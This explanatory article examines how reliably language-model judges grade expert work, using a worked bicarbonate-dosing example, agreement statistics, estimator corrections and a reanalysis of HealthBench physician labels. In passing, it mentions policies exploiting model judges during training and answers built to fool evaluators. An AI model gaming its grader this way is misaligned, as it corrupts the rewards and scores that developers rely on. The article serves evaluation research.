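# How reliable language-model judges are on expert work and on problems they cannot solve

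## Model judges and the experts they stand in for

A language-model judge is a language model that grades another model's output. A developer gives it a question, the other model's answer and marking instructions, and it returns a verdict. Researchers call this practice "LLM-as-a-judge", where LLM stands for large language model, and it spread quickly from 2023. Developers use judges mainly to measure how well models perform on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions, and to train models. In training, the verdicts become the reward that the graded model, called the policy, learns to maximize.

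A program can grade many answers without a model judge. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) uses programs wherever they suffice: string matching for short factual answers, an expression checker for mathematics, and test cases for code. For five other question sets, including one of medical exam questions, a small language model reads the question, the true answer and the predicted answer, then replies YES or NO. Those sets also have answer keys, but the answers are worded freely, so string matching would often grade them incorrectly.

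Most expert work, such as a discharge summary or a legal memo, has no answer key, so string matching can't check it. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews 134 healthcare studies that used model judges and gives practical reasons for using them. Expert grading is slow and expensive, which limits how many outputs anyone can evaluate. Older automatic measures count overlapping words, which is a poor guide to whether a treatment plan is safe. Because the judge stands in for an expert, the natural way to test it is to compare its verdicts with expert labels, which are qualified humans' verdicts on the same outputs.

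### Four kinds of verdict

One medical question can show how the formats differ. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes a question about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65 kg man in the first four hours of treatment. He has severe metabolic acidosis, a dangerous excess of acid in the blood, and a base deficit of 40 milliequivalents (mEq) per litre. The usual formula gives 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780 mEq, but the dataset's reference answer recommends about 150 mEq because correcting the imbalance too fast can do harm. Suppose a language model does this calculation correctly and then recommends the full 780 mEq.

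In the accept-or-reject format, the judge returns a single word, which here should be "incorrect". Scoring is easy because a model's score is the share of its answers that the judge accepts, but the format does not distinguish a near miss from nonsense.

A judge can instead give a score, typically from 1 to 10. The scoring prompt in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) lists helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail as factors to consider. The 780 mEq answer might get a 5 for its clear working or a 1 for its dose, and such a prompt doesn't determine which. Zheng and colleagues also warn that absolute scores may change if the judge model changes.

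The third format is a choice between two answers. The judge sees the 780 mEq answer beside one that recommends 150, and names the better one or declares a tie. Comparing is often easier than scoring, but the winner can still be wrong. If the answers were 780 and 600, the judge could pick one even though both are wrong. The order of the answers can also change the verdict. When Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, pairs of deliberately similar answers and swapped their positions, its verdict stayed the same in only 65% of cases. Their remedy was to run every comparison in both orders and count a win only if both runs agreed.

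The last format is the rubric, a list of weighted criteria that the judge marks one by one as met or not met. The table gives a shortened rubric for the bicarbonate question, with the weights that Gunjal and colleagues assign to "essential", "important", "optional" and "pitfall" items. The right-hand column shows how a careful judge might mark the 780 mEq answer, assuming it also cites the patient's values and explains what the base deficit means.

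| Criterion | Weight | 780 mEq answer |
|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula correctly | 1.0 | met |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | 1.0 | not met |
| Explains why the first correction is only partial | 0.7 | not met |
| Shows the steps, then notes the lower, safer dose | 0.7 | not met |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values accurately | 0.7 | met |
| Interprets the base deficit | 0.3 | met |
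| Mentions the risk of correcting too fast | 0.9 | not met |

The reward is the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight:

r = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ

where wⱼ is the weight of criterion j, and cⱼ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. Here that comes to 2.0 / 5.3, or about 0.38. An answer that recommends more than five times the reference dose collects over a third of the available reward, though a physician who had to accept or reject it would presumably reject it. Partial credit may be what a developer wants in training, where a half-right answer ought to beat gibberish. It does mean that a judge can mark every criterion correctly and still produce a total that no expert would endorse.

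The *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025), which describes a system trained to write research reports, found that judges agreed less with human experts, and with one another, on criteria marked "partially satisfied". The developers gave no reward unless an answer met the criterion in full.

It also matters who wrote the rubric. Physicians wrote the criteria for HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 health conversations. Gunjal and colleagues produced the bicarbonate rubric by prompting GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, with the reference answer. A model therefore both wrote and applied the rubric, and an expert could influence the verdict only by writing the reference answer.

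### With and without a reference answer

A reference answer is a solution, known or believed to be correct, that the judge receives along with the answer it is grading. A reference-free judge receives only the question and the answer to be graded. The difference is large for the bicarbonate question, because a reference-free judge has to work out the 150 mEq from medical knowledge, while a judge with the reference only has to compare 780 with 150.

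Zheng and colleagues saw the effect in a small test on ten mathematics questions, each run twice with the order of the answers swapped. With the ordinary prompt, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 runs. When they had GPT-4 solve each problem separately first and added its solution to the judging prompt as a reference, the failures fell to 3 of 20. The sample is tiny, but some of the failures were on elementary problems that GPT-4 could solve on its own and misgraded because the wrong answers in the prompt misled it.

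A reference answer helps a judge only if it is correct. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) checked 40 reference answers that GPT-4 had written for the mathematics and reasoning questions in MT-Bench, Zheng and colleagues' chat benchmark. They found that 15 were either wrong or reached the right result by invalid reasoning.

Judges can make mistakes even when they are given a correct reference answer. *Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) tested thirteen judge models in about the easiest setting available, trivia questions with short reference answers. Human graders matched their own majority verdict about 98.5% of the time. Even the best models fell short of the humans, and the scores those models gave could differ from the human scores by up to 5 points. Many of the thirteen sometimes misgraded an answer that repeated the reference word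 for word. These models date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones would surely do better at trivia. But expert work, unlike trivia, can have more than one good answer. Two sound treatment plans can differ, and a judge that relies on one as its reference may mark down the other.

### Verdicts as reward

Reinforcement learning trains a model, called the policy, by rewarding some of its outputs more than others. In a typical run by Gunjal and colleagues, the policy was Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and the judge was GPT-4o-mini. The policy produced 16 answers to each question, and the judge scored them. The training algorithm then adjusted the policy's weights to make answers with above-average scores more likely and the rest less likely, and repeated the process with new questions. The policy receives only scores from the judge and can learn without seeing a correct answer. If the judge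 gave high scores to confident answers of 780 mEq, training would teach the policy to recommend 780 mEq.

Rubric judges can supply a reward for training where no program can. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) notes that training on exact matches and unit tests requires a verifiable truth to match, and rubric judges have become a common way around this limit. On a held-out part of HealthBench, a policy that Gunjal and colleagues trained on plain reference-free scores got 23.9% overall. The score rose to 31.7% when the judge also saw a reference answer during training, and to 35.9% when it saw a rubric drawn from the reference. However, GPT-4o-mini both supplied the reward and graded the finished policies, so the gains show that the policies improved by that judge's reading of the physicians' criteria, but not whether physicians would have seen the same improvement.

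### What the 2023 result measured

People who defend model judges often cite Zheng and colleagues' finding that GPT-4 agreed with human graders 85% of the time, while the humans agreed with one another 81% of the time. On its face, this suggests that the judge is as good as a second human grader.

In the MT-Bench study, 58 people, mostly graduate students, voted on which of two chat answers they preferred. The answers came from six models responding to 80 two-part questions in eight categories, from roleplay to coding. One task is to write a travel blog post about Hawaii. Zheng and colleagues call them experts by comparison with ordinary crowd workers, but the voters were not professionals, such as physicians or lawyers, judging work in their own fields.

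The 85% also excludes ties and order-dependent verdicts. With those included, GPT-4 agreed with humans 66% of the time and humans agreed with one another 63% of the time. The judge still does about as well as the humans, but both figures are much lower. Some of the comparisons were also easy. The six models ranged from GPT-4 down to LLaMA-13B, which had no training as a chat assistant, and agreement rose from about 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for the most lopsided pairs. Someone choosing between two strong models can expect agreement near 70%.

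Preference and correctness can differ sharply in expert work. Krumdick and colleagues had financial professionals write 160 questions with definite answers. One asks for the expense for the first nine months of a two-year telephone lease with payments of $3,000, $9,000 and $9,000, and the correct answer is $7,875. A preference vote may well favor a fluent, courteous and neatly laid out answer that gives the wrong figure. When *JudgeBench* (2024) tested judges on pairs of one correct and one wrong answer, a judge built on GPT-4o scored 56.57% overall, not far above chance, even though its prompt told it to work out its own answer first. The 2023 study therefore established that a strong model can predict which chat answer people will like, but left open whether a model can tell a correct expert answer from an incorrect one.

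### Two decisions and two intuitions

Someone with a particular judge and a particular field has two decisions to make. May this judge report scores? And may it supply reward?

A judge can make some kinds of error and still be useful for reporting scores. One that is equally harsh on every model will give scores that are too low but may still rank the models correctly. Thakur and colleagues found that a program that only checked whether the reference answer appeared in the response ranked nine models almost exactly as humans did, although it disagreed with the humans on many individual answers. A developer can also have experts grade a small sample and use their grades to correct the judge's verdicts on the rest. But *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* proves that when the judge is no more accurate than the model under evaluation, no such correction can save more than half of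 the expert labels a study would need without a judge.

A judge that is reliable enough to rank models might not be reliable enough to supply reward, because training changes the answers it sees. A mistake that the judge rarely makes on a benchmark can become common once training favours whatever triggers it. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) reports that judges prompted to mark school mathematics, without being specially trained for it, are easy to exploit in this way.

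People tend to approach both decisions with one of two intuitions about grading, and the two conflict.

One argument for using model judges is that checking is easier than solving. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, gives the example of sudoku, which takes many attempts to solve but is trivial to check. The essay *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, a defence of OpenAI's plan to have AI systems help with safety research, extends the point to smartphones, employees and academic papers. A paper for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS takes more than 1,000 hours to write and about 12 to review, yet separate committees agree on 77% of decisions to accept or reject. However, if a conference rejects three papers in four, two committees deciding at random in that proportion would already agree more than 60% of the time, so the 77% is less impressive than it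 sounds. If the principle holds for expert work, a judge could grade answers that it could not have produced.

The opposite intuition is that nobody can mark an exam they would fail. A grader who does not know the safe dose cannot tell that 780 mEq is too much, and may find the wrong answer more persuasive because its arithmetic is tidy. On this view, the judge needs the same knowledge as the expert it replaces, and a reference answer helps because it supplies that knowledge.

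Both camps accept that the difficulty of checking an answer, relative to producing it, depends on the task. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) contrasts sudoku with problems such as checking a matrix product, where verifying takes essentially the same knowledge as solving. Wei grants that fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it, and adds that an answer key or good tests can make a hard check easy. The OpenAI essay cautions that answers constructed to fool the evaluator may be much harder to evaluate than ordinary ones, which matters directly when the evaluation is used as a reward.

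Most expert questions have some parts that a non-expert can check and others that take expertise. In the bicarbonate case, anyone with a calculator can confirm that 40 × 65 × 0.3 is 780, but knowing that the patient should get about 150 takes the same medical training as writing the prescription.

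## Measuring a judge against expert labels

Few developers test their judges against experts. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) cites an analysis of research papers on language generation in which fewer than 8% of the studies that used a model judge explicitly validated it against human judgment.

To compare a judge with experts properly, the developer first samples answers and has at least two experts label each one. The developer then settles the experts' disagreements, measures how often they agree with each other, and only after that scores the judge.

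### Collecting the labels

The expert-labeled answers should come from the models that the judge will grade. A judge's error rates depend partly on the answers it grades, so rates measured on an old model's answers may be wrong for a new model's.

A random sample shows how the judge does in ordinary use, but it may contain too few wrong answers to test well whether the judge can reject them. If a model is right 80% of the time, 200 random answers include about 40 wrong ones. Oversampling doubtful answers yields more wrong ones, but the results then need reweighting to describe ordinary use. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), a study of how models respond when users disagree with them, instead spread a sample of 320 responses across models, tasks and domains.

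The experts should label blind, without seeing the judge's verdicts or each other's. An expert who has read the judge's verdict may be influenced by it, and then the agreement rate partly measures the judge against itself. In *Tiny Moves* (2026), a paper on refining hypotheses with language models, two raters labelled blind, using the exact prompt the judge received.

Vaugrante and Hagendorff's accuracy test has a form of this problem. They had judges mark 600 answers to very hard exam questions, using 60 combinations of model, prompt and reasoning effort, and gave the judges the verified answers. When at least 90% of the combinations agreed, the researchers used the majority verdict as the true label. They labelled 553 answers this way and resolved the other 47 by hand. Most of the majority labels are probably right, since the judges had the verified answers. But any mistake that nearly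 all the judges shared would count as a correct verdict, so the average accuracy of 96.5% may be too high.

Having a second expert label every response doubles the labeling cost. To save money, the epistemic-authority study had its second expert label only 100 of the 320 responses, which made its estimate of agreement less precise. An agreement rate of 80% on 100 answers has a margin of error of about 8 points either way.

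When experts disagree, researchers need a rule for deciding which label to use. A majority vote needs a third expert. Discussion takes time, and the more senior person may win. Dropping the disputed answers is easy, but it removes the hard cases and so makes the judge look better than it is. *Tiny Moves* counted an error only if both raters had flagged it, so a judge is penalized for catching an error that one expert missed. The choice of rule can change the result substantially. Li and colleagues describe a healthcare study in which the same judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority of experts only 51% of the time.

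### Expert–expert agreement as the yardstick

Suppose two experts each give the right verdict on 90% of answers, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will agree with each other 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), so a judge that agrees with one of them 82% of the time is doing as well as a second expert would. Even an infallible judge would agree with either expert only 90% of the time, so it would fail a developer's requirement of 95%.

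A judge's agreement with experts and the experts' agreement with each other should be measured against the same kind of label, either a single expert's answer or a majority vote. If three experts are each right 90% of the time, their majority vote is right about 97% of the time, because individual mistakes get outvoted. A judge that is also right 90% of the time agrees with that majority on 88% of answers. This looks better than the 82% agreement between two experts, even though the judge is no more accurate than either of them.

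*The Collaboration Tax* (2026) reports a similar result, with four experts checking a judge of multi-agent transcripts. It measures agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. For spotting fabricated values, kappa was 0.707 between the judge and the experts' majority vote, but only 0.398 among the experts themselves. The paper attributes the gap to the vote averaging out differences in the experts' strictness, so the result doesn't show that the judge is better than an expert.

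*Judge's Verdict* (2025) uses a fairer method. It computes the judge's kappa with each of three human annotators, averages the results, and compares the average with the kappa among the humans, which was 0.801. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) also compared its judge with individual annotators, on whether responses violated a rubric. The judge agreed with a human 86.7% of the time, while two humans agreed with each other 88.9% of the time.

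A judge's agreement with experts means less when the experts disagree with each other. In the epistemic-authority study, kappa on one of the four sets of labels was 0.52 between judge and human and 0.54 between humans. The judge could replace either annotator with little loss, but neither the judge's labels nor the annotators' are reliable enough to treat as the truth. Agreement rates also don't show whether errors repeat. When several experts vote, their slips partly cancel, but a judge that gets a point of medicine wrong will probably get it wrong on every run.

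### Scoring the judge

Suppose experts have labelled 1,000 answers from one model and found 800 correct. The judge accepts 95% of the correct answers and 50% of the wrong ones.

| | Experts: correct | Experts: wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts | 760 | 100 | 860 |
| Judge rejects | 40 | 100 | 140 |
| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

Raw agreement is the share of answers on which the judge and the experts give the same verdict, here (760 + 100) / 1,000 = 86%. That is only 6 percentage points above the 80% that a judge would score by accepting every answer.

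If the same judge, with the same two rates, grades a weaker model that gets only 200 of 1,000 answers right, it accepts 190 correct answers and 400 wrong ones. Agreement falls to 59%, and only 32% of the accepted answers are right, against 88% before. The judge is no less accurate on either kind of answer, but it now grades four times as many wrong answers and accepts half of them.

The two rates that stayed fixed are the most informative numbers to report:

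true-positive rate (TPR) = correct answers accepted / all correct answers

false-positive rate (FPR) = wrong answers accepted / all wrong answers

Both rates are needed, since a judge can reach a TPR of 100% by accepting everything. TPR − FPR is called Youden's J, which is 0 for a judge that guesses and 1 for a perfect one. Here it is 0.45. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend choosing judges by J because, unlike accuracy or F1, it doesn't depend on the mix of right and wrong answers. But J gives the two kinds of error equal weight. A judge that accepts 50% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones also has a J of 0.45. The two judges would have very different effects in training, where the policy learns to produce whatever the judge accepts.

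Cohen's kappa corrects raw agreement for luck:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the raw agreement, and pₑ is the agreement expected if the judge and the experts accepted answers at their actual rates but independently of each other. In the first case, the experts accept 80% of answers and the judge accepts 86%, so pₑ = 0.80 × 0.86 + 0.20 × 0.14 = 0.716, and κ = (0.86 − 0.716) / (1 − 0.716) ≈ 0.51.

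Kappa can reveal when a high agreement rate comes mostly from annotators giving the same common label. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025) had three models annotate the same answers. In one category, all three labeled nearly every answer "false", so their agreement rate was high, but kappa was low because they disagreed on which few answers to label "true". However, kappa also depends on the proportion of correct answers. For the weaker model in the worked example, it drops to 0.26 although the judge's error rates are the same. Kappas from two studies are therefore hard to compare unless the proportions of correct answers are similar. The same is true of the verbal grades that often accompany them, such as "substantial" for the 0.71 in *EUDAIMONIA*.

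Macro-F1 gives equal weight to the two verdicts. Each verdict has an F1 score, which falls both when the judge gives that verdict wrongly and when it fails to give it:

F1 = 2 × (times judge and experts both give the verdict) / (times the judge gives it + times the experts give it)

macro-F1 = (F1 for "accept" + F1 for "reject") / 2

HealthBench uses macro-F1 for rubric criteria, with "met" and "not met" in place of "accept" and "reject". In the first case, F1 is 2 × 760 / (860 + 800) = 0.92 for "accept" and 2 × 100 / (140 + 200) = 0.59 for "reject", which average to 0.75. Reporting only the "accept" score would hide the judge's main weakness. Macro-F1 still changes with the mix of answers, and it doesn't show whether a judge is too lenient or too harsh.

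If the judge gives scores instead of verdicts, the developer can compute the AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. For a judge that only accepts or rejects, this equals (TPR + 1 − FPR) / 2, or 0.725 here. AUC measures how well the judge ranks correct answers above wrong ones, and it doesn't depend on the pass mark. A judge that gave every correct answer a 9 and every wrong answer an 8 would have a perfect AUC of 1, but with a pass mark of 7 it would accept every answer.

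| Statistic | 800 correct | 200 correct | 800 correct, judge accepts everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 86% | 59% | 80% |
| Accepted answers that are right | 88% | 32% | 80% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.51 | 0.26 | 0 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| True-positive rate | 95% | 95% | 100% |
| False-positive rate | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| AUC | 0.725 | 0.725 | 0.5 |

Graded scores need a statistic that treats a near miss as better than a wild one. Quadratic weighted kappa does this by penalizing each disagreement by the square of its size:

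κ_w = 1 − Σ (i − j)² Oᵢⱼ / Σ (i − j)² Eᵢⱼ

Oᵢⱼ is the share of answers that the expert scores i and the judge scores j, and Eᵢⱼ is the share expected if the two scored independently. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) used weighted kappa for a five-level score. Its judge exactly matched the combined label of five experts in 66.7% of cases, but the weighted kappa was 0.84 because most disagreements were small.

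Weighted kappa can give too much credit for near misses. If the expert uses levels 1 to 4 equally often and the judge always scores one level higher, they never agree, but the weighted kappa is 0.71 and the ordinary correlation between their scores is 1. If a pass requires a 4, this judge wrongly passes every answer the expert scored 3.

Developers still quote raw agreement most often, but it guarantees little about how accurately a judge scores models. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* proves that a judge with agreement r can misstate a model's score by as much as 1 − r in either direction. At 85% agreement, one model could score 15 points too high and another 15 too low. Without further assumptions, the judge is guaranteed to rank two models correctly only if their true scores differ by more than 30 points, and leading models usually differ by a few points.

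The type of error a judge makes matters more than the number of errors. The paper used Llama 3 70B, which was right on 79% of the questions in the knowledge test MMLU, to grade ten leading models against its own answers. This badly scrambled their ranking. A simulated judge that was right only 60% of the time but made random mistakes preserved the ranking almost perfectly. Vaugrante and Hagendorff also found that judges with similar accuracy could differ greatly in leniency, which they define as the share of a judge's mistakes in which it accepts a wrong answer. Switching the judge model changed this share by up to 56.1 percentage points.

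### Correcting the judge's score

In the worked example the judge reports an accuracy of 86% for a model that is right 80% of the time, and 59% for one that is right 20% of the time. A true gap of 60 points shrinks to 27, which is 60 multiplied by J. Since the error rates are known, the developer can undo the distortion. If θ is the model's true accuracy, the share of answers that the judge accepts is

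p = θ × TPR + (1 − θ) × FPR

Solving for θ gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which two epidemiologists published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

θ̂ = (p − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

For the first model this is (0.86 − 0.50) / (0.95 − 0.50) = 0.80, and for the second it is (0.59 − 0.50) / (0.95 − 0.50) = 0.20. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that the method assumes the judge does better than guessing, meaning its TPR exceeds its FPR.

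In practice the two rates are estimates from a limited number of expert labels, and dividing by J magnifies their errors. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the approximate variance:

Var(θ̂) ≈ [ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² FPR(1 − FPR)/m₀ + θ² TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁ ] / J²

where n is the number of answers that only the judge has graded, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of wrong and correct answers that experts have labelled. Suppose the judge grades 1,000 answers from the first model, and experts label a separate random 200, of which 160 are correct and 40 wrong. The 95% margin is then about 10 points either way. Had the developer thrown the judge away and averaged the experts' 200 labels, the margin would have been about 5.5 points.

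So correction can be worse than having no judge. Lee and colleagues calculate that a judge equally good at accepting correct answers and rejecting wrong ones must do both at least 85% of the time before correction can beat using the experts' labels alone, however many answers the judge grades. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two answers, was good enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on an easier benchmark.

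A different correction wastes less of what the experts provide. Prediction-powered inference, in a tuned version called PPI++, starts from the experts' average on the labelled sample and uses the judge only to adjust for a lucky or unlucky sample:

θ̂ = expert average + λ × (judge's acceptance rate on the unlabelled answers − its rate on the labelled ones)

The weight λ depends on how informative the judge is. If the judge is useless, λ goes to zero and only the experts' average remains. In the example, the margin falls from 5.5 points to about 4.9. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that even the untuned version is more precise than Rogan–Gladen in large samples unless the judge is perfect. On Chatbot Arena votes, the Rogan–Gladen intervals covered most of the scale from 0 to 1, while the PPI++ intervals were about a third as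 wide.

An advantage of the older estimator is that a developer can reuse its labels. Suppose the experts labelled only the first model's answers, and the judge then graded the second model. Rogan–Gladen still returns 20%, because the only figures it needs from the labels are the judge's TPR and FPR. A method that subtracts the judge's average overstatement on the first model, 6 points, from the second model's 59% would report 53%. Lee and colleagues show that the estimator stays unbiased when the proportion of correct answers changes, as long as the judge's TPR and FPR stay the same.

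A judge's error rates often differ from one model to another, which can make the corrected accuracy wrong. For example, a judge might accept 95% of correct answers from either of two models, but 50% of the first model's wrong answers and 70% of the second's, because the second's are more persuasive. If the second model is right 20% of the time, the judge would accept 75% of its answers. The formula with the first model's rates would then put the second model's accuracy at (0.75 − 0.50) / (0.95 − 0.50), or 56%.

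*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows this happening with real models. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered multiple-choice questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro. The judge, Mistral Large, read their reasoning with the final answer removed and decided whether it led to the correct option. On biology, Gemma was actually 4.8 points more accurate, but the judge rejected a quarter of Gemma's correct answers and only about 1% of Qwen's, so its raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the judge's error rates on Qwen put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49 points, which would have looked like strong evidence that Qwen was the better model.

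Using separate labels for each model removed the false confidence but still didn't produce an accurate estimate. Rogan–Gladen's interval for Gemma then ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. PPI++ got the direction right but put Gemma about 14 or 15 points ahead, three times its true lead. The judge was close to guessing on Gemma's answers, with a J of only 0.09, so no formula could recover much information from its verdicts.

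Fiedler advises developers to report J for each model, and the difference in J between models, with confidence intervals. These figures can help detect a problem but can't rule one out. On mathematics, the difference in J was small enough to be due to chance and the two models were practically tied, yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. Uncorrected scores can also be far too high. On the law questions, Mistral Large accepted 72% of Gemma's answers when 33% were right.

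Some developers have no expert labels. Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Judging LLMs on a Simplex*, prove that these developers can still rank models from a judge's accept-or-reject verdicts, if the judge has the same error rates for all the models and does better than guessing. From the acceptance rates of 86% and 59%, a developer could tell that the first model is better, but not that the true figures are 80% and 20%. With three or more score levels, even the ranking can be impossible to recover, however many answers the judge grades, because different patterns of judge error can fit the same scores and imply different rankings. Fiedler's biology result suggests that the condition of equal error rates is hard to meet.

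### How many expert labels a judge can save

A judge that must be corrected with expert labels is worth having only if it reduces the total number of labels needed. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* shows that no unbiased method can reduce that number by more than half when the judge agrees with the experts at least half the time, but no more often than the graded model is right. This is usually the case when an older judge evaluates a new model.

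The first of the proof's two steps shows that, for a given set of expert labels and judge verdicts, no unbiased method has a lower variance than optimally tuned prediction-powered inference. The paper derives this from the Cramér–Rao bound, a general limit on how precise an unbiased estimate can be. Even unlimited judge verdicts can reduce the number of expert labels needed by at most a fraction ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the experts'. The other fraction, 1 − ρ², is the share of uncertainty about an answer that remains after seeing the judge's verdict.

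The second step is to show that at least half of the uncertainty remains. The paper proves this for accept-or-reject judges by direct maximization, and also gives a shorter, more general argument. Each verdict can be replaced with r, the probability that an answer with that verdict is correct. The remaining variance is then the average of r(1 − r). Let a be the average probability that r assigns to the truth. It equals the average of r² + (1 − r)², which is 1 − 2 × the average of r(1 − r), so the remaining variance is (1 − a)/2. If the model is right with probability b and the judge is no more accurate than the model, then a is at most b, and the remaining variance is at least (1 − b)/2. The variance before seeing any verdict was b(1 − b), so the share that remains is at least 1/(2b). Because b is at most 1, this share is at least one half.

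For example, suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 answers right. The judge rejects all 100 wrong answers and also 100 correct ones, so it agrees with the experts 90% of the time, the same as the model's accuracy. Every answer it accepts is right, but only half of the 200 it rejects are wrong, because the judge makes as many mistakes as the model does. Using this judge can reduce the number of expert labels needed by 44%, and the reduction approaches 50% as the model and the judge both become more accurate.

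The theorem assumes that every answer is simply right or wrong, that the experts label a random sample, and that the correction method treats the judge as a black box and doesn't model which questions are hard for it. Comparing the judge's agreement to the model's accuracy makes sense only if judging is about as hard as answering. When judging is much easier, the judge can be far more accurate than the model, and the ceiling doesn't apply.

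Real savings are often smaller than the ceiling. In the paper's tests on MMLU, with accept-or-reject verdicts, judges such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet could save more than half of the labels only when grading Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. The theorem's limit does not apply to the judge in the worked example, because the judge agrees with the experts more often (86%) than the model is right (80%), but that judge can still save only 27% of the labels.

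The maximum share of expert labels a judge can save rises as the judge becomes more accurate relative to the model. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model could save up to three-quarters of the labels. Someone checking a small model with a much stronger judge may need few experts, but someone checking a new flagship model with last year's judge should expect to need at least half the labels they would need without a judge.

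## Agreement with physicians

OpenAI released its health benchmark, HealthBench, with a large test of the benchmark's judge, GPT-4.1. Physicians read a conversation, a model's response and one criterion, then judged whether the response met the criterion. GPT-4.1 answered the same question about the same responses. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) reanalysed the physicians' labels, which consisted of 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases. Each case was one criterion applied to one response, and about 94% of the cases received judgments from exactly two physicians.

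GPT-4.1 had a macro-F1 of 0.709 against the physicians' labels. The physicians' macro-F1 against one another ranged from 0.57 to 0.73, depending on the theme of the conversation. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) gives almost the same range, 0.572 to 0.706, for model against physician. By this measure, the judge agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with one another.

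But one physician's marks predicted another's poorly. Physicians marked 77% of criteria as met and disagreed with each other on 22.5% of cases. Someone who marked every criterion as met without reading anything would have agreed with a physician about as often as another physician did. If two physicians each mark 77% of criteria as met and differ on 22.5%, their macro-F1 is about 0.68 and their kappa is only about 0.36.

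The test also covered only 34 "consensus" criteria, which recur across many conversations. HealthBench has other criteria that a physician wrote for just one conversation, and any estimate of GPT-4.1's accuracy on those would be an extrapolation from this test.

### Why physicians disagree

In Borgohain and Mariathas's statistical model, differences between criteria accounted for 15.8% of the variation in the labels, and differences between physicians accounted for 2.4%. The remaining 81.8% was specific to the case. Removing the votes of the seven most unusual physicians lowered the disagreement rate by 0.06 percentage points. No two medical specialties differed significantly in how often their cases caused disagreement. Physicians grading within their own specialty did not agree more often, but this test was weak because the researchers had to guess each physician's specialty from the cases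 they graded.

Graders disagreed more often when a conversation was missing information or unclear. A separate group of physicians had tagged some of the conversations by the kind of uncertainty they contained. Graders disagreed on 28.0% of cases where the conversation lacked context or was ambiguously worded, compared with 13.2% where there was no uncertainty. Where the uncertainty was purely medical, because doctors don't know the answer, they disagreed on 13.4%, about the same as where there was none. But the tags explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, and most of the rest has no known cause.

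Borgohain and Mariathas conclude that GPT-4.1's 0.709 mostly reflects a ceiling set by the physicians rather than a weakness of the model. Whether they are right depends on what makes up the unexplained disagreement, as two extreme cases show.

If every case has a right answer and each physician misses it 13% of the time, at random, two physicians will disagree on about 22.5% of cases, as they did in HealthBench. A judge that never erred would agree with each physician 87% of the time, so a judge that only matched a second physician would be almost ten points below the maximum. The disagreement rate would also be 22.5% if 45% of cases were toss-ups, on which physicians divide evenly, and physicians all agreed on the rest. But then no judge could agree with a physician more than 77.5% of the time, so a judge that matched a second physician would already be at the maximum.

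The HealthBench labels can't show how much of the physicians' disagreement comes from slips, because no physician graded the same case twice. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists reread breast biopsies with atypia, a borderline finding, and matched their own earlier reading only 53% of the time. If physicians are similarly inconsistent when grading chatbots, a good part of their disagreement comes from slips, and a language-model judge could do better than they do.

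### Newer checks of rubric graders

OpenAI released a successor, HealthBench Professional, in April 2026, with 525 tasks drawn from clinicians' conversations with ChatGPT. According to OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026), a slide summary of the benchmark, the grader is GPT-5.4 at low reasoning effort. The summary describes it as more capable than the original grader but gives no figure for its agreement with physicians. Such a figure would be useful because GPT-5.4 also graded its own answers, which it produced running inside ChatGPT for Clinicians. It scored 64.1 on writing and documentation, while physicians with unlimited time and internet access scored 32.1. The gap may be real, but a developer would want to know whether GPT-5.4 grades its own writing as strictly as a physician's.

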